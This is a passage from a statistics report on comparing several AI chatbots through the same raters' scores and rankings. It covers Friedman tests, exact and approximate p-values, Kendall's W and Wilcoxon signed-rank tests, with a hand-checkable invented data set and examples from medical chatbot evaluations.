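# Comparing several AI systems from the same raters' ratings and rankings: Friedman tests, corrected Wilcoxon tests and mixed models

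## Ratings and rankings of several systems by the same raters

Researchers often compare AI systems by asking several people to judge the systems' answers to the same questions. Each person either scores every answer or ranks the answers from best to worst. The researchers then test whether the systems differ and, if so, which ones. Because the same people judge every system, each person's scores are linked, and tests designed for separate groups of people are unsuitable. Researchers commonly use a Friedman test, which works on ranks, and then compare the systems in pairs.

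In this report, a *system* is a model or chatbot being compared, and *k* is the number of systems. A *rater*, usually a person but sometimes another language model, scores or orders the outputs. An *item* is a question, prompt or case that every system answers.

Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, ran a typical study of this kind. The two surgeons asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 30 questions of the kind patients have while recovering from lumbar fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae in the lower back. They used the models available to free users in March and April 2026. They removed anything that identified the source of the 90 answers, then shuffled the answers. Three other neurosurgeons scored every answer from 1 to 4 for accuracy and for four aspects of quality. With *k* = 3 systems, 30 items and three raters,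 accuracy alone produced 270 ratings.

### A data set small enough to check by hand

The data below are invented, because 270 ratings are too many to work through by hand. Eight raters each give an overall score from 0 to 100 to each of three systems, A, B and C. The right-hand columns show the ranks of each rater's three scores, where 1 is best.

| Rater | A | B | C | Rater's mean | Rank of A | Rank of B | Rank of C |
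|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 60 | 50 | 55.7 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 70 | 69 | 62 | 67.0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 65 | 63 | 55 | 61.0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 51 | 46 | 40 | 45.7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 66 | 59 | 48 | 57.7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 58 | 49 | 35 | 47.3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 74 | 62 | 60 | 65.3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 70 | 54 | 58 | 60.7 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 63.9 | 57.8 | 51.0 | 57.5 | 1.125 | 2.000 | 2.875 |

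Six of the eight raters put A first, B second and C third. Rater 1 puts B first, three points ahead of A. Rater 8 puts A first but rates C above B, 58 to 54. The last three numbers in the bottom row are the *mean ranks*. A system's mean rank is the average of its ranks from the eight raters.

### Why one rater's scores belong together

Raters 2 and 4 both put system A first and system C last, but rater 2 is more lenient. Rater 2's lowest score, 62 for C, is higher than rater 4's highest, 51 for A, so comparing only those two scores would make C look better than A. Much of the variation in the 24 scores comes from differences between raters. The raters' means range from 45.7 to 67.0, a spread of about 21 points, while the systems' means differ by at most 13.

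A rater's leniency affects all of their scores, so scores from the same rater tend to be correlated. If rater 2 gave A a 70, a high score for B from them is less surprising. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) estimate leniency directly in *Rating the Raters*, using a model with separate terms for each rater's severity, the thing rated and the question on the rating form.

Scores on the same question are also linked, because a hard question tends to lower every system's score. In the lumbar fusion study, all three chatbots averaged exactly 3.00 for patient safety on each of two questions, one about when to shower and one about wound discharge, well below their overall averages of about 3.7 to 3.8.

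The remedy is older than computing. Statisticians call a set of scores that they compare only with each other a *block*, and write *n* for the number of blocks. The engineering handbook of the US standards institute NIST explains the idea, in NIST's *Randomized block designs*, with a semiconductor factory that wants to compare four dosages of an implant material. Every furnace run comes out a little different. If each test wafer goes through its own run, the differences between runs get mixed up with the differences between dosages. If four wafers with four different dosages share a run, the engineers can compare them within it, and the peculiarities of that run affect all four. A rater is like a furnace run. The handbook writes the model as

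$$Y_{ij} = \mu + T_i + B_j + \text{random error}$$

where $\mu$ is the general mean, $T_i$ is the effect of treatment *i* (here, the system) and $B_j$ is the effect of block *j* (here, the rater). Take two systems' scores from the same rater and subtract one from the other. Both $\mu$ and $B_j$ cancel, which leaves the difference between the two systems plus noise. Rater 2 scores A 8 points above C and rater 4 scores A 11 points above C. On that comparison the lenient rater and the severe one nearly agree.

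But subtraction removes only a constant shift, and raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. Rater 6 spreads the three systems over 23 points and rater 2 over 8. Ranking within the block removes this difference too, because both raters' scores become the ranks 1, 2 and 3.

In the worked example, every system appears in every block, so the data form a *complete block design*. If some raters had seen only two of the three systems, the design would be incomplete and the ordinary Friedman test would not apply.

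Blocks can be questions or test cases instead of raters. Kara and Işık averaged their three surgeons' scores for each answer and made each question a block, so their *n* is 30. Karaca, Başer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, did the same with 30 scenarios about complications of wisdom-tooth surgery, and call the item the "natural blocking unit". Machine-learning comparisons may have no raters. In *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026), which compares ways to adapt language models to many languages, each block is an evaluation case that combines a benchmark, task, language and metric. Counting all 270 ratings as separate pieces of evidence is a mistake, discussed in its own section.

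### What a rank keeps and what it throws away

A *rating* is a score for one output on a fixed scale. A *ranking* is one rater's ordering of the systems' outputs. Raters can supply rankings directly, or an analyst can derive them from ratings, as in the table above.

Most rating scales in this field have four or five steps and yield *ordinal data*, which are ordered categories with no known distances between them. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that the steps of a five-point satisfaction scale could be relabeled 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information. This would greatly change an average of the ratings but not their ranking. Researchers have long disagreed about whether averages of ratings are therefore meaningless.

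Ratings often tie. In the lumbar fusion study, 207 of the 270 accuracy ratings were the top mark of 4, and a surgeon who gave all three chatbots a 4 on a question expressed no preference among them. Ratings also depend on how lenient the rater is. Pearce and Erosheva (2022), in *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores*, give the example of one judge's 5 out of 10 meaning the same as another judge's 7.

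A ranking has no room for leniency, and the reason is arithmetic. However generous the rater, the ranks handed out are 1, 2, and so on up to *k*, and they sum to

$$1 + 2 + \dots + k = \frac{k(k+1)}{2}.$$

With three systems, each rater's ranks sum to 6, so the ranks from eight raters sum to 48, with 9 for A, 16 for B and 23 for C. A system can rise in a ranking only if another falls, so the ranks one rater gives to two systems depend on each other even when the rater orders the systems at random. Their correlation is then −1/(*k* − 1), or −0.5 for three systems.

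A system's rank therefore also depends on which other systems are compared. Removing system C from the table improves rater 8's rank for B from 3 to 2, although B's score stays at 54. Readers cannot tell from a ranking whether the systems were all good or all very bad.

Tied systems usually get the average of the places they occupy, which keeps the sum of the ranks the same. Scores of 4, 4 and 3, for example, become ranks 1.5, 1.5 and 3, which still add up to 6. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) had three professional translators rank sets of five candidate translations for 886 text segments, with ties allowed, but then closed the gaps in the rankings, so that 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 became 1, 2, 3, 4, 4. These ranks add up to 14 instead of the 15 required for five systems. Standard Friedman software corrects this by re-ranking each block, but an average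 of the gap-free ranks is not a mean rank in the sense used here.

Ranking discards the size of the gaps between systems. Rater 2 puts A one point above B and rater 8 puts A twelve points above C, but both gaps become a single place. In *Modeling Preferences*, Pearce and Erosheva (2023) describe the information in a ranking as local, meaning that it doesn't show whether first and second place were nearly equal or far apart. They also report the complaint that rankings can force judges to draw distinctions they don't see. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which deals with language models as raters, describes a similar trade-off between scoring answers one at a time, which makes subtle differences hard to detect, and comparing them side by side, which can exaggerate unimportant differences, such as tone.

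The gaps between scores hold some information even when nobody knows how each rater uses the scale, although many people who work with crowdsourced ratings believe that only the order is worth keeping. Wang and Shah (2018) proved this for an extreme case in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. Two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random, and each reviewer's scale may be distorted in any way that preserves order. No reviewer has seen both items, so there is no ranking to use, and the obvious baseline is a coin toss. Wang and Shah instead choose the item with the higher score with a probability that is above one half and increases with the gap between the scores. This method picks the better item more often than a coin toss does, whatever the distortion, though possibly by very little. An analyst who keeps only ranks therefore loses some information in exchange for protection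 against raters' habits, which seems reasonable for eight raters who use a 100-point scale as differently as those in the table.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

A and C differ by almost 13 points on average in the worked data. Eight other raters would have produced a different number, so we use statistical tests to judge whether chance alone could easily produce a difference this large.

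A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that there is no difference. In a block design, the null hypothesis is that the systems are interchangeable, so each rater is equally likely to produce any of the possible orders (six for three systems). The analyst computes a test statistic, a number that grows as the data depart from that expectation. The *p-value* is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true.

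Suppose five raters compare two systems and all five prefer the same one. If the systems were interchangeable, each preference would be a coin toss, and the p-value is the probability that all five tosses would land the same way, 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the result significant when the p-value is at most 0.05. When the null hypothesis is true, rejecting it is a *false positive*, and this threshold limits the chance of one to 5% per test. A test can also miss a real difference, and its *power* is the probability of detecting one. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025) gives 0.80 as the conventional target for power. With the five raters above, this test has no power, because the p-value stays above 0.05 even when they are unanimous, however much better one system is. A sixth rater who agreed would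 bring it down to 0.031.

Two misreadings of p-values matter particularly when comparing AI systems. The first is to treat the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that it is calculated under the whole set of assumptions, so a small value may mean that another assumption failed, such as the independence of the blocks. The second is to conclude from a large p-value that the systems are equal. Kara and Işık found no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.158), but they calculated that 30 questions gave them 80% power only for a gap of about half a standard deviation between two chatbots, so they could easily have missed a smaller gap.

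### The usual sequence and its rival

Comparing every pair of *k* systems takes *k*(*k* − 1)/2 tests, which is three tests for three systems and 28 for eight. Each test can give a false positive, so the chance of getting at least one grows with the number of tests. Researchers therefore tend to work in two stages. They first run an *omnibus test*, a single test of whether any of the systems differ. If it is significant, they run *post-hoc tests* to find which ones differ.

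For linked ratings, the omnibus test is usually Friedman's, which ranks the scores within each block and measures how far apart the mean ranks are. The post-hoc tests are usually Wilcoxon signed-rank tests on each pair of systems, with Holm's correction, which raises the p-values to allow for the number of tests. Eminovic, Levita and colleagues (2025) used this procedure in *Comparison of Multiple State-of-the-Art Large Language Models for Patient Education*, in which two radiologists scored four chatbots on 121 patient questions about CT and MRI scans. They chose the Friedman test because the measurements were repeated and the scale was ordinal. Kara and Işık used the same procedure and found a difference in overall quality, the sum of the four quality scores (Friedman p = 0.002). Gemini scored lower than ChatGPT (corrected Wilcoxon p = 0.018) and Claude (p = 0.001), with no significant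 difference between the other two. The gap was about half a point on a scale from 4 to 16.

The alternative is a *mixed model*, a single regression fitted to the individual scores. It contains a term for each system and *random effects*, which are deviations for particular raters or items that the model treats as draws from a wider population. The analyst does not have to average over raters first, and the model estimates raters' leniency and item difficulty directly. A version for ordinal ratings, the cumulative link mixed model, does not assume equal distances between the steps of the scale. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) used ordinal mixed models to check its main analysis of experts' ratings of AI counsellors, and found differences between the counsellors on all five outcomes.

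Syiem and Velloso would like researchers to use such models much more often. They sampled 94 papers from CHI 2024, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and counted the methods used to analyse ordinal data. They found 56 uses of the Friedman test, 61 of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and 8 of the cumulative link mixed model.

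## The Friedman test

An analyst uses the Friedman test to judge whether the systems' rank sums differ by more than would be expected by chance. Milton Friedman published it in 1937 to avoid the normality assumption in *analysis of variance* (ANOVA), the standard method for comparing several means. ANOVA compares the variation between the systems' means with the variation that remains after accounting for systems and raters. Demšar (2006) urged machine-learning researchers to use the Friedman test after finding that many papers at a leading conference compared every pair of classifiers separately instead of testing them all together.

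### From rank sums to a test statistic

If the three systems in the worked example are interchangeable, each is equally likely to come first, second or third in a rater's order. With *k* interchangeable systems, each system's rank has mean (*k* + 1)/2 and variance (*k*² − 1)/12. The sum of system *j*'s ranks from *n* independent raters, $R_j$, therefore has mean *n*(*k* + 1)/2 and variance *n*(*k*² − 1)/12.

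For eight raters and three systems, a rank sum has a mean of 16 and a variance of 5.33 under the null hypothesis, so its standard deviation is 2.31. System B's rank sum is 16. System A's is 9 and system C's is 23, each 7 from the mean, or about three standard deviations.

To combine these deviations into one number, square each, divide by the variance and add the results. This gives 49/5.33 + 0 + 49/5.33 = 18.375. If the systems were interchangeable, each of the *k* terms would average 1. But the rank sums must add up to 48, so once two of them are known the third follows. Friedman's statistic allows for this with a factor of (*k* − 1)/*k*:

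$$\chi^2_F = \frac{k-1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\left(R_j - \frac{n(k+1)}{2}\right)^2}{n(k^2-1)/12} = \frac{12}{nk(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j - \frac{n(k+1)}{2}\right)^2$$

In the example, $\chi^2_F$ = 12/96 × (49 + 0 + 49) = 12.25.

With many raters, the rank sums are approximately normal, so the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 *degrees of freedom*, the number of rank sums that are free to vary. Three systems give 2 degrees of freedom, and the probability of a value above *x* is then $e^{-x/2}$. For 12.25 this is 0.0022, so the analyst rejects the hypothesis that A, B and C are interchangeable.

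### Exact p-values and better approximations

With only eight raters, the exact p-value can be calculated. Each rater can rank the systems in six possible orders, so there are 6⁸ = 1,679,616 possible sets of rankings, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. Of these, 1,446 give a statistic of 12.25 or more, so the exact p-value is 1,446/1,679,616 = 0.00086. When there are too many arrangements to count, a computer can estimate the p-value by shuffling the ranks within each block many thousands of times and recording how often the statistic is at least as large as the observed one.

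Published tables of exact critical values serve the same purpose. For three systems and eight blocks, the University of York's *Upper Critical Values for the Friedman Test* gives 6.25 at the 5% level and 9.00 at the 1% level. The table has no entry for three systems and two blocks, because even two raters in full agreement would not give a significant result.

The chi-squared p-value in the example is about two and a half times the exact one. *An improved nonparametric test and sample size procedures* (Jan and Shieh, 2025) gives the variance of Friedman's statistic under the null hypothesis as 2(*k* − 1)(*n* − 1)/*n*. This is always a little below the chi-squared distribution's variance of 2(*k* − 1), and in the example it is 3.5 instead of 4. Large values are therefore usually rarer than the approximation implies, which makes the test *conservative*, meaning that it rejects a true null hypothesis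 less often than the threshold allows. The problem grows with the number of systems. Lecture slides from the University of Auckland suggest using the chi-squared approximation only with more than ten blocks and more than five systems, and the example meets neither condition.

Iman and Davenport proposed a remedy in 1980, which is to run an ordinary ANOVA on the within-block ranks. Every rater's ranks have the same mean, so there is no variation between raters to remove. In the example, the squared deviations of all 24 ranks from their mean of 2 add up to 16. The differences between systems account for 12.25 of this, and 3.75 is left over. Dividing each part by its degrees of freedom gives

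$$F = \frac{12.25/2}{3.75/14} = 22.9, \qquad\text{or in general}\qquad F = \frac{(n-1)\chi^2_F}{n(k-1)-\chi^2_F}$$

with *k* − 1 and (*k* − 1)(*n* − 1) degrees of freedom. This version tends to be *liberal*, meaning that it rejects too often, although Iman and Davenport found the error smaller than that of chi-squared. Jan and Shieh derive another F statistic, which matches the mean and variance of Friedman's statistic more closely:

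$$F_L = \frac{(k+1)(n-1)\chi^2_F}{(k-1)\left[n(k+1)-2-\chi^2_F\right]}$$

Its degrees of freedom are *k* − 1 and (*n* − 1)(*k* + 1). For the worked data, the four methods give these results:

| Method | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact permutation | 12.25 | 0.00086 |
| Chi-squared, 2 degrees of freedom | 12.25 | 0.0022 |
| Iman-Davenport F, 2 and 14 | 22.9 | 0.00004 |
| Jan and Shieh's F, 2 and 28 | 9.66 | 0.0006 |

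All four lead to the same decision, but the Iman-Davenport p-value is too small by a factor of more than 20, so its later decimal places mean little in a study of this size.

The choice of approximation can also change the conclusion. Jan and Shieh reanalyse an old experiment on cotton, with five levels of potash in the soil and three blocks. Friedman's statistic is 8.8, which gives p = 0.066 with chi-squared, 0.020 with Iman-Davenport and 0.036 with their own method. The exact critical value in the York table is 8.533, so the exact test rejects at the 5% level, while the chi-squared version does not. They also checked the approximations against exact critical values for three to five systems and three to eight blocks. All three F methods they tried did better than chi-squared, though with three systems the errors had no consistent direction. For a study with few raters, it is simplest to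 compute the exact or shuffled p-value instead of an approximation.

### Ties

Ties make the ranks less variable than the formula supposes, so the uncorrected statistic is too small. The correction, which appears in the manual page Unistat's *Friedman Two-Way ANOVA* and which standard software applies automatically, is to divide the statistic by

$$1 - \frac{\sum (t^3 - t)}{nk(k^2-1)}$$

where *t* is the number of scores in each group of tied scores within a block.

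If rater 1 had given both A and B a 60, each would get a rank of 1.5, and the rank sums would be 8.5, 16.5 and 23. The uncorrected statistic would then be 13.19. The tied pair contributes 2³ − 2 = 6 to the tie correction, so the divisor is 1 − 6/192 = 0.969 and the corrected statistic is 13.61.

If a rater gives all the systems the same score, the correction for ties has the same effect as deleting that rater. Likewise, if every chatbot gets full marks on 20 of a study's 30 questions, the test effectively compares them on the other ten. The exact version of the test needs no correction because the computer shuffles the ranks within each block, including tied ranks.

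### Kendall's W

The statistic reaches its maximum, *n*(*k* − 1), when all the raters produce the same order. Dividing by this maximum gives *Kendall's W*, a measure of how far the blocks agree on the order of the systems:

$$W = \frac{\chi^2_F}{n(k-1)}$$

In the example, W = 12.25/16 = 0.77.

W is closely related to the average correlation between raters. Quade (1979), in *Using Weighted Rankings in the Analysis of Complete Blocks*, writes the Friedman statistic as (*k* − 1)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r̄*], where *r̄* is the average Spearman correlation (the correlation between two sets of ranks) over all pairs of raters. Of the 28 pairs among the eight raters, 15 have identical orders and a correlation of 1, 12 have a correlation of 0.5, and one (raters 1 and 8) has a correlation of −0.5. The average is 0.732, so the statistic is again 2 × (1 + 7 × 0.732) = 12.25.

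The formula also shows why a small p-value need not mean strong agreement. With 100 raters and three systems, a W of only 0.05 gives a statistic of 10 and a p-value of 0.007. In very small studies, W can overstate agreement, because it averages 1/*n* even when all the raters order the systems at random. With eight raters, that average is 0.125. Researchers also use W as an effect size, and a later section compares it with other measures.

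### An example from oral surgery

Isleyen and Aydemir (2026), in *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, report both the Friedman statistic and W. The two oral surgeons wrote 36 questions (12 open-ended, 12 multiple-choice and 12 true/false) on drugs used in oral and maxillofacial surgery. On April 1, 2026, they asked ChatGPT 5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Sonnet each question once through the public websites. They scored the 108 answers themselves, in random order and without knowing which chatbot had written each one. Each answer received three scores from 1 to 5, for accuracy, completeness and usefulness or their equivalents. They gave the same score 91% of the time, never differed by more than one point, and resolved disagreements by discussion.

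This left one total per answer, from 3 to 15, with the question as the block and *n* = 36. Claude averaged 14.75, Gemini 14.17 and ChatGPT 12.86. The Friedman statistic was 47.91, and dividing it by 36 × 2 = 72 gives 0.665, the W they report. The same division reproduces W for each type of question:

| Questions | Friedman statistic | W | ChatGPT and Gemini, p | ChatGPT and Claude, p | Gemini and Claude, p |
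|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended (12) | 18.59 | 0.775 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.352 |
| Multiple-choice (12) | 14.89 | 0.620 | 0.094 | 0.003 | 0.750 |
| True/false (12) | 15.17 | 0.632 | 0.094 | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| All (36) | 47.91 | 0.665 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.006 |

The pairwise p-values come from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests with Bonferroni correction. For Gemini and Claude on multiple-choice questions, the table gives 0.750 but the paper's text gives 0.094. The table's value fits the effect size printed beside it, so the mistake is probably in the text.

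Across all 36 questions, every pair differed significantly. ChatGPT did worst on the open-ended questions, averaging 11.83, compared with 13.50 on multiple-choice and 13.25 on true/false. Isleyen and Aydemir point out that the open-ended questions were also harder, so the format may not be the cause.

They also conclude that Gemini and Claude are clinically equivalent, because the two did not differ significantly on any single type of question, but this doesn't follow. A test on only twelve questions can easily miss a difference, and the two did differ significantly across all 36 (p = 0.006). By the same reasoning, ChatGPT and Gemini would be equivalent on multiple-choice and true/false questions too.

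W measures how consistently the systems come out in the same order, regardless of how far apart their scores are. It would be the same whether a chatbot beat its rivals by one point on every question or by ten. Isleyen and Aydemir call a W of 0.665 a large effect, but in their study Claude and ChatGPT were less than two points apart on a scale with a range of 12, and Claude had full marks on 27 of the 36 questions.

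### The null hypothesis

The null hypothesis, as Quade states it, is that the scores within each block are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping the systems' labels would leave the joint distribution of the scores unchanged. For data that are rankings from the start, *The rate of convergence of some asymptotically chi-square distributed statistics* (2016) states the hypothesis as independent rankings with every permutation equally likely. The only other assumption is that the blocks are independent of each other. The scores need not be normal, and raters can differ in leniency and spread by any amount.

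Many descriptions of the test name a different hypothesis. *Sensitivity Analysis of Ruin of an Insurance Company in Ghana* (2024) gives it as equal group medians. *A practical evaluation of statistical methods*, which deals with patients' questionnaires, gives it as equal means. The R Documentation page for *friedman.test* refers to equal "location parameters". These descriptions all work if the distributions of the systems' scores can differ only by a constant shift. If the distributions differ in shape, the descriptions can be badly wrong.

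The Friedman test can reject its null hypothesis even when all the systems have the same median score. For example, three systems might have scores that are independent apart from the rater's leniency, which does not affect the ranks. Scores for A and B are spread evenly between 40 and 60, while C scores 50 in 60% of cases and 80 in the other 40%. All three medians are 50, but C beats A 70% of the time, because it wins half the time when it scores 50 and always when it scores 80. The expected ranks, where 1 is best, are 1.6 for C and 2.2 for each of the others. With enough raters, the test will almost certainly reject the null hypothesis, and anyone who took it for a test of medians would wrongly report that the medians differ.

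Now suppose C's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100 instead. C is then erratic, ranking first in 47% of cases and last in another 47%, while A and B are steady. The three systems are clearly not interchangeable, but each has an expected rank of 2, so adding raters does not tend to separate their rank sums. As the number of raters grows, the rejection rate of the chi-squared version at the 5% level settles at about 5.6%. That rate is far too low for detecting that C is erratic, and slightly too high for a researcher who only wants to know whether one system is better on average.

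In simulations, St Laurent and Turk (2013, *The effects of misconceptions on the properties of Friedman's test*) found that using the Friedman test to detect differences in location could produce more false positives than the threshold allows when the treatments differed in variance or skew. Even when the false-positive rate was right, the test could have less power than expected.

Grendár (2026), in *Detection coherence of tests*, concludes that researchers should abandon the Friedman test and other tests that have a "blind spot", a set of differences that the test cannot detect with any amount of data. The blind spot disappears if the systems have a consistent order within the blocks, with the better system more likely to exceed any given score, but Grendár objects that nobody can confirm this from the data.

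Abandoning the test seems too drastic when the question is which system raters tend to place higher, since the researcher then wants to detect differences in expected rank. But a chatbot can be erratic, answering some questions brilliantly and inventing facts in others. Researchers can guard against this by reporting how often each system came first, second and third, which would reveal a system with a mean rank of 2 and no second places. In the worked data, A was first seven times and second once, and C was last seven times and second once, so there is no sign of an erratic system.

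### Power and ANOVA on ranks

With two systems, the Friedman test becomes the *sign test*, which uses only the number of raters who prefer each system. If *a* of the *n* raters prefer system A, the formula reduces to

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{(2a-n)^2}{n}$$

Seven of the eight raters in the example preferred A to B, which gives a Friedman statistic of 36/8 = 4.5. The chi-squared p-value is 0.034, but the exact probability of a split at least this uneven in eight fair coin tosses is 18/256 = 0.070, so the approximation again changes whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level. Rater 1 preferred B by three points and rater 8 preferred A by sixteen, but the test gives both preferences equal weight.

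In the blog post *Beware the Friedman test!*, Baguley calls the test an "impostor". The post draws on a 1993 paper by Zimmerman and Zumbo, who showed that the Friedman test extends the sign test and has similarly modest power. Textbooks often present it as the extension of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to three or more conditions, but the Wilcoxon test also ranks the sizes of the differences across raters, while the Friedman test makes no comparison across raters.

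They give the Friedman test's efficiency relative to ANOVA as 0.955*k*/(*k* + 1) for normally distributed data and large samples. This is 0.64 for two systems, 0.72 for three, 0.76 for four and 0.85 for eight. With three systems, a Friedman test therefore needs about 42 raters to match the power of an ANOVA with 30.

A small example by Quade, with three treatments and seven blocks, shows the size of the loss. ANOVA gives p = 0.010, the exact Friedman test gives p = 0.051, and Quade's own method gives p = 0.005. His method gives more weight to blocks in which the treatments are further apart because, if all blocks are equally noisy, an order based on large gaps is more likely to be the true order than one based on small gaps.

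Baguley recommends a simpler method, which is to rank all *nk* scores together and then run an ordinary repeated-measures ANOVA on the ranks. In the worked example, the 24 scores receive ranks from 1 for the lowest (rater 6's 35 for C) to 24 for the highest (rater 7's 74 for A). The ANOVA still removes the differences between raters and gives F = 14.6 on 2 and 14 degrees of freedom, with p = 0.0004. Extreme scores have limited influence, as in any rank method, but the sizes of the gaps between scores are no longer lost completely. ANOVA software also offers contrasts and corrections for multiple comparisons. The discussion under *Don't do the Wilcoxon* (2015), a statistics blog post, includes a similar argument that an analyst who has decided to use ranks may as well fit a model to them.

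Ranking the whole sample also has a drawback, because it lets the raters' leniency affect the results again. Rater 3 scored A 10 points above C, and rater 4 scored it 11 points above. In the pooled ranks, rater 3's gap is 10 places but rater 4's is only 5, because rater 4 is severe and there are few other scores at the bottom of the scale. The same difference in quality therefore counts for more or less depending on which part of the scale the rater uses, and the ANOVA model, in which raters differ only by a constant, no longer holds.

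The CBU statistics Wiki, a guide from a Cambridge research unit, cites a 1991 paper by Akritas as showing that ANOVA on rank-transformed scores is not valid for repeated measures. *Comparing Mean Ranks for Repeated Measures Data* (Agresti and Pendergast, 1986) had already proposed an alternative that uses the same kind of ranks and is valid under more general conditions. *Rank Methods for Combination of Independent Experiments in Analysis of Variance* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1962) instead subtracted an estimate of each block's level before ranking all the scores together. The aligned rank transform still uses this idea.

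### When ranking within raters is the better choice

The figure of 0.72 assumes normal errors and raters who differ only in leniency, which are the conditions ANOVA is designed for. If the errors instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than the normal, the factor of 0.955 becomes 1.5, and the Friedman test with three systems is slightly more efficient than ANOVA on the raw scores (1.5 × 3/4 = 1.125).

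Differences in how raters use the scale are a stronger reason to use the Friedman test than the distribution of the scores. According to notes from the University of Amsterdam, only the order within each row (one rater's scores) counts, so multiplying a row by a positive constant doesn't change the result. If rater 2 had scored the systems 90, 60 and 10 instead of 70, 69 and 62, the Friedman statistic would still be 12.25, but the result of an ANOVA would change, whether it was run on the scores or on pooled ranks. Because only order counts, the Friedman test also isn't affected by unequal steps in the scale.

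Methods that use the size of the gaps between scores need those gaps to mean the same thing for every rater. Quade warns that if blocks with widely spread scores are simply noisier, they deserve less weight, and the weighted method "may then be grossly inefficient", as may ordinary ANOVA. Rater 6's scores are far more spread out than rater 2's. Rater 6 may have seen larger differences or may just like to use the whole scale, and we can't tell which from one set of scores per rater. The case for using the gaps is stronger with two surgeons who have practised with a shared rubric than with eight strangers using a slider from 0 to 100.

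When raters rank the systems directly, as the professional translators in the previous section did, there are no gaps between ratings for the test to discard. Pooling the ranks makes no difference, because every rater has used the same numbers, and an ANOVA on the pooled ranks gives the Iman-Davenport F again. Criticisms of the test's low power therefore apply to ratings that the analyst has turned into ranks.

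### Missing scores

The ordinary Friedman test needs complete blocks, so some software, including Unistat, drops any row with a missing value. If a study has eight raters and each skips a different answer, the software drops all eight rows, leaving no data to test.

Two extensions handle incomplete blocks. *Durbin's test* is for designs that are deliberately incomplete but balanced: every rater sees the same number of systems, every system has the same number of raters, and every pair of systems appears together equally often. For example, a study of seven chatbots could show each rater only three.

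The *Skillings-Mack test* allows for irregular gaps, as long as each block has at least two scores. The analyst ranks the scores within each block, subtracts the block's average rank from each rank, and multiplies the result by $\sqrt{12/(k_i+1)}$, where $k_i$ is the number of systems scored in block *i*. If rater 8 had not scored C, A's first place out of two would count as 2 × (1 − 1.5) = −1. A first place out of three counts as 1.73 × (1 − 2) = −1.73, so ranking first among more systems counts for more. As *The Impact of Visual Input and Support Area Manipulation on Postural Control* explains, the test gives the same result as Friedman's when there are no missing scores or ties, and the same result as Durbin's when the gaps are balanced.

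Both extensions assume that scores are missing either by design or completely at random. This assumption failed in the postural-control study, which compared balance tasks of increasing difficulty. Some patients with fractured vertebrae could not complete the hardest tasks, so the missing scores were those that would have been worst. A chatbot that refuses difficult questions creates the same problem, because leaving out its refusals means ranking it only on the questions it answered. A researcher who regards a refusal as a failure should therefore rank the refusal lowest instead of treating it as missing.

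## The Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two systems

To find out which of A, B and C differ, most researchers follow the Friedman test with the signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945. The test uses one number from each rater, the difference between their scores for the two systems. According to *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026), a critique of its use in information retrieval, Wilcoxon wanted to simplify calculations before computers existed, not to handle data that aren't normally distributed.

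### From differences to a p-value

The test uses each rater's score for A minus their score for B. In order of size, ignoring their signs, the eight differences are 1, 2, −3, 5, 7, 9, 12 and 16. Their ranks are 1 to 8, with 1 for the smallest. Only rater 1 preferred B, and that difference, −3, has rank 3. The ranks of the negative differences therefore add up to 3 and those of the positive differences to 33.

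If A and B are interchangeable, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive, whatever its size. Eight differences have 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of signs, all equally likely. In five of them the negative ranks add up to 3 or less: no negative differences, only rank 1, only rank 2, only rank 3, or ranks 1 and 2 together. In another five the positive ranks add up to 3 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 10/256 = 0.039.

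The table gives the same calculation for all three pairs, alongside the sign test.

| Pair | Differences in order of size | Smaller rank sum | Patterns at least as extreme | Wilcoxon p | Sign test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 1, 2, −3, 5, 7, 9, 12, 16 | 3 | 10 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| B − C | 2, −4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 14 | 2 | 6 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| A − C | 7, 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 18, 23 | 0 | 2 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

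None of these p-values allows for the fact that there are three comparisons, which a later section deals with.

Programs report different rank sums for the same test. For A and B, the Python library SciPy gives the smaller sum, 3, while the statistical language R gives the positive sum, 33, which it labels V. For large samples, both can use a normal approximation, in which the positive sum has mean *n*(*n* + 1)/4 and variance *n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/24.

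R can also estimate the size of the difference. It averages every possible pair of differences, including each difference with itself, and takes the median of these averages, known as the *pseudomedian* (R Project, *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*). For A and B there are 36 averages, 33 positive and 3 negative, which match the rank sums. The pseudomedian is 6.25 points. The fourth smallest and fourth largest averages, 1 and 12, bound a 96% confidence interval.

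### What the extra power costs

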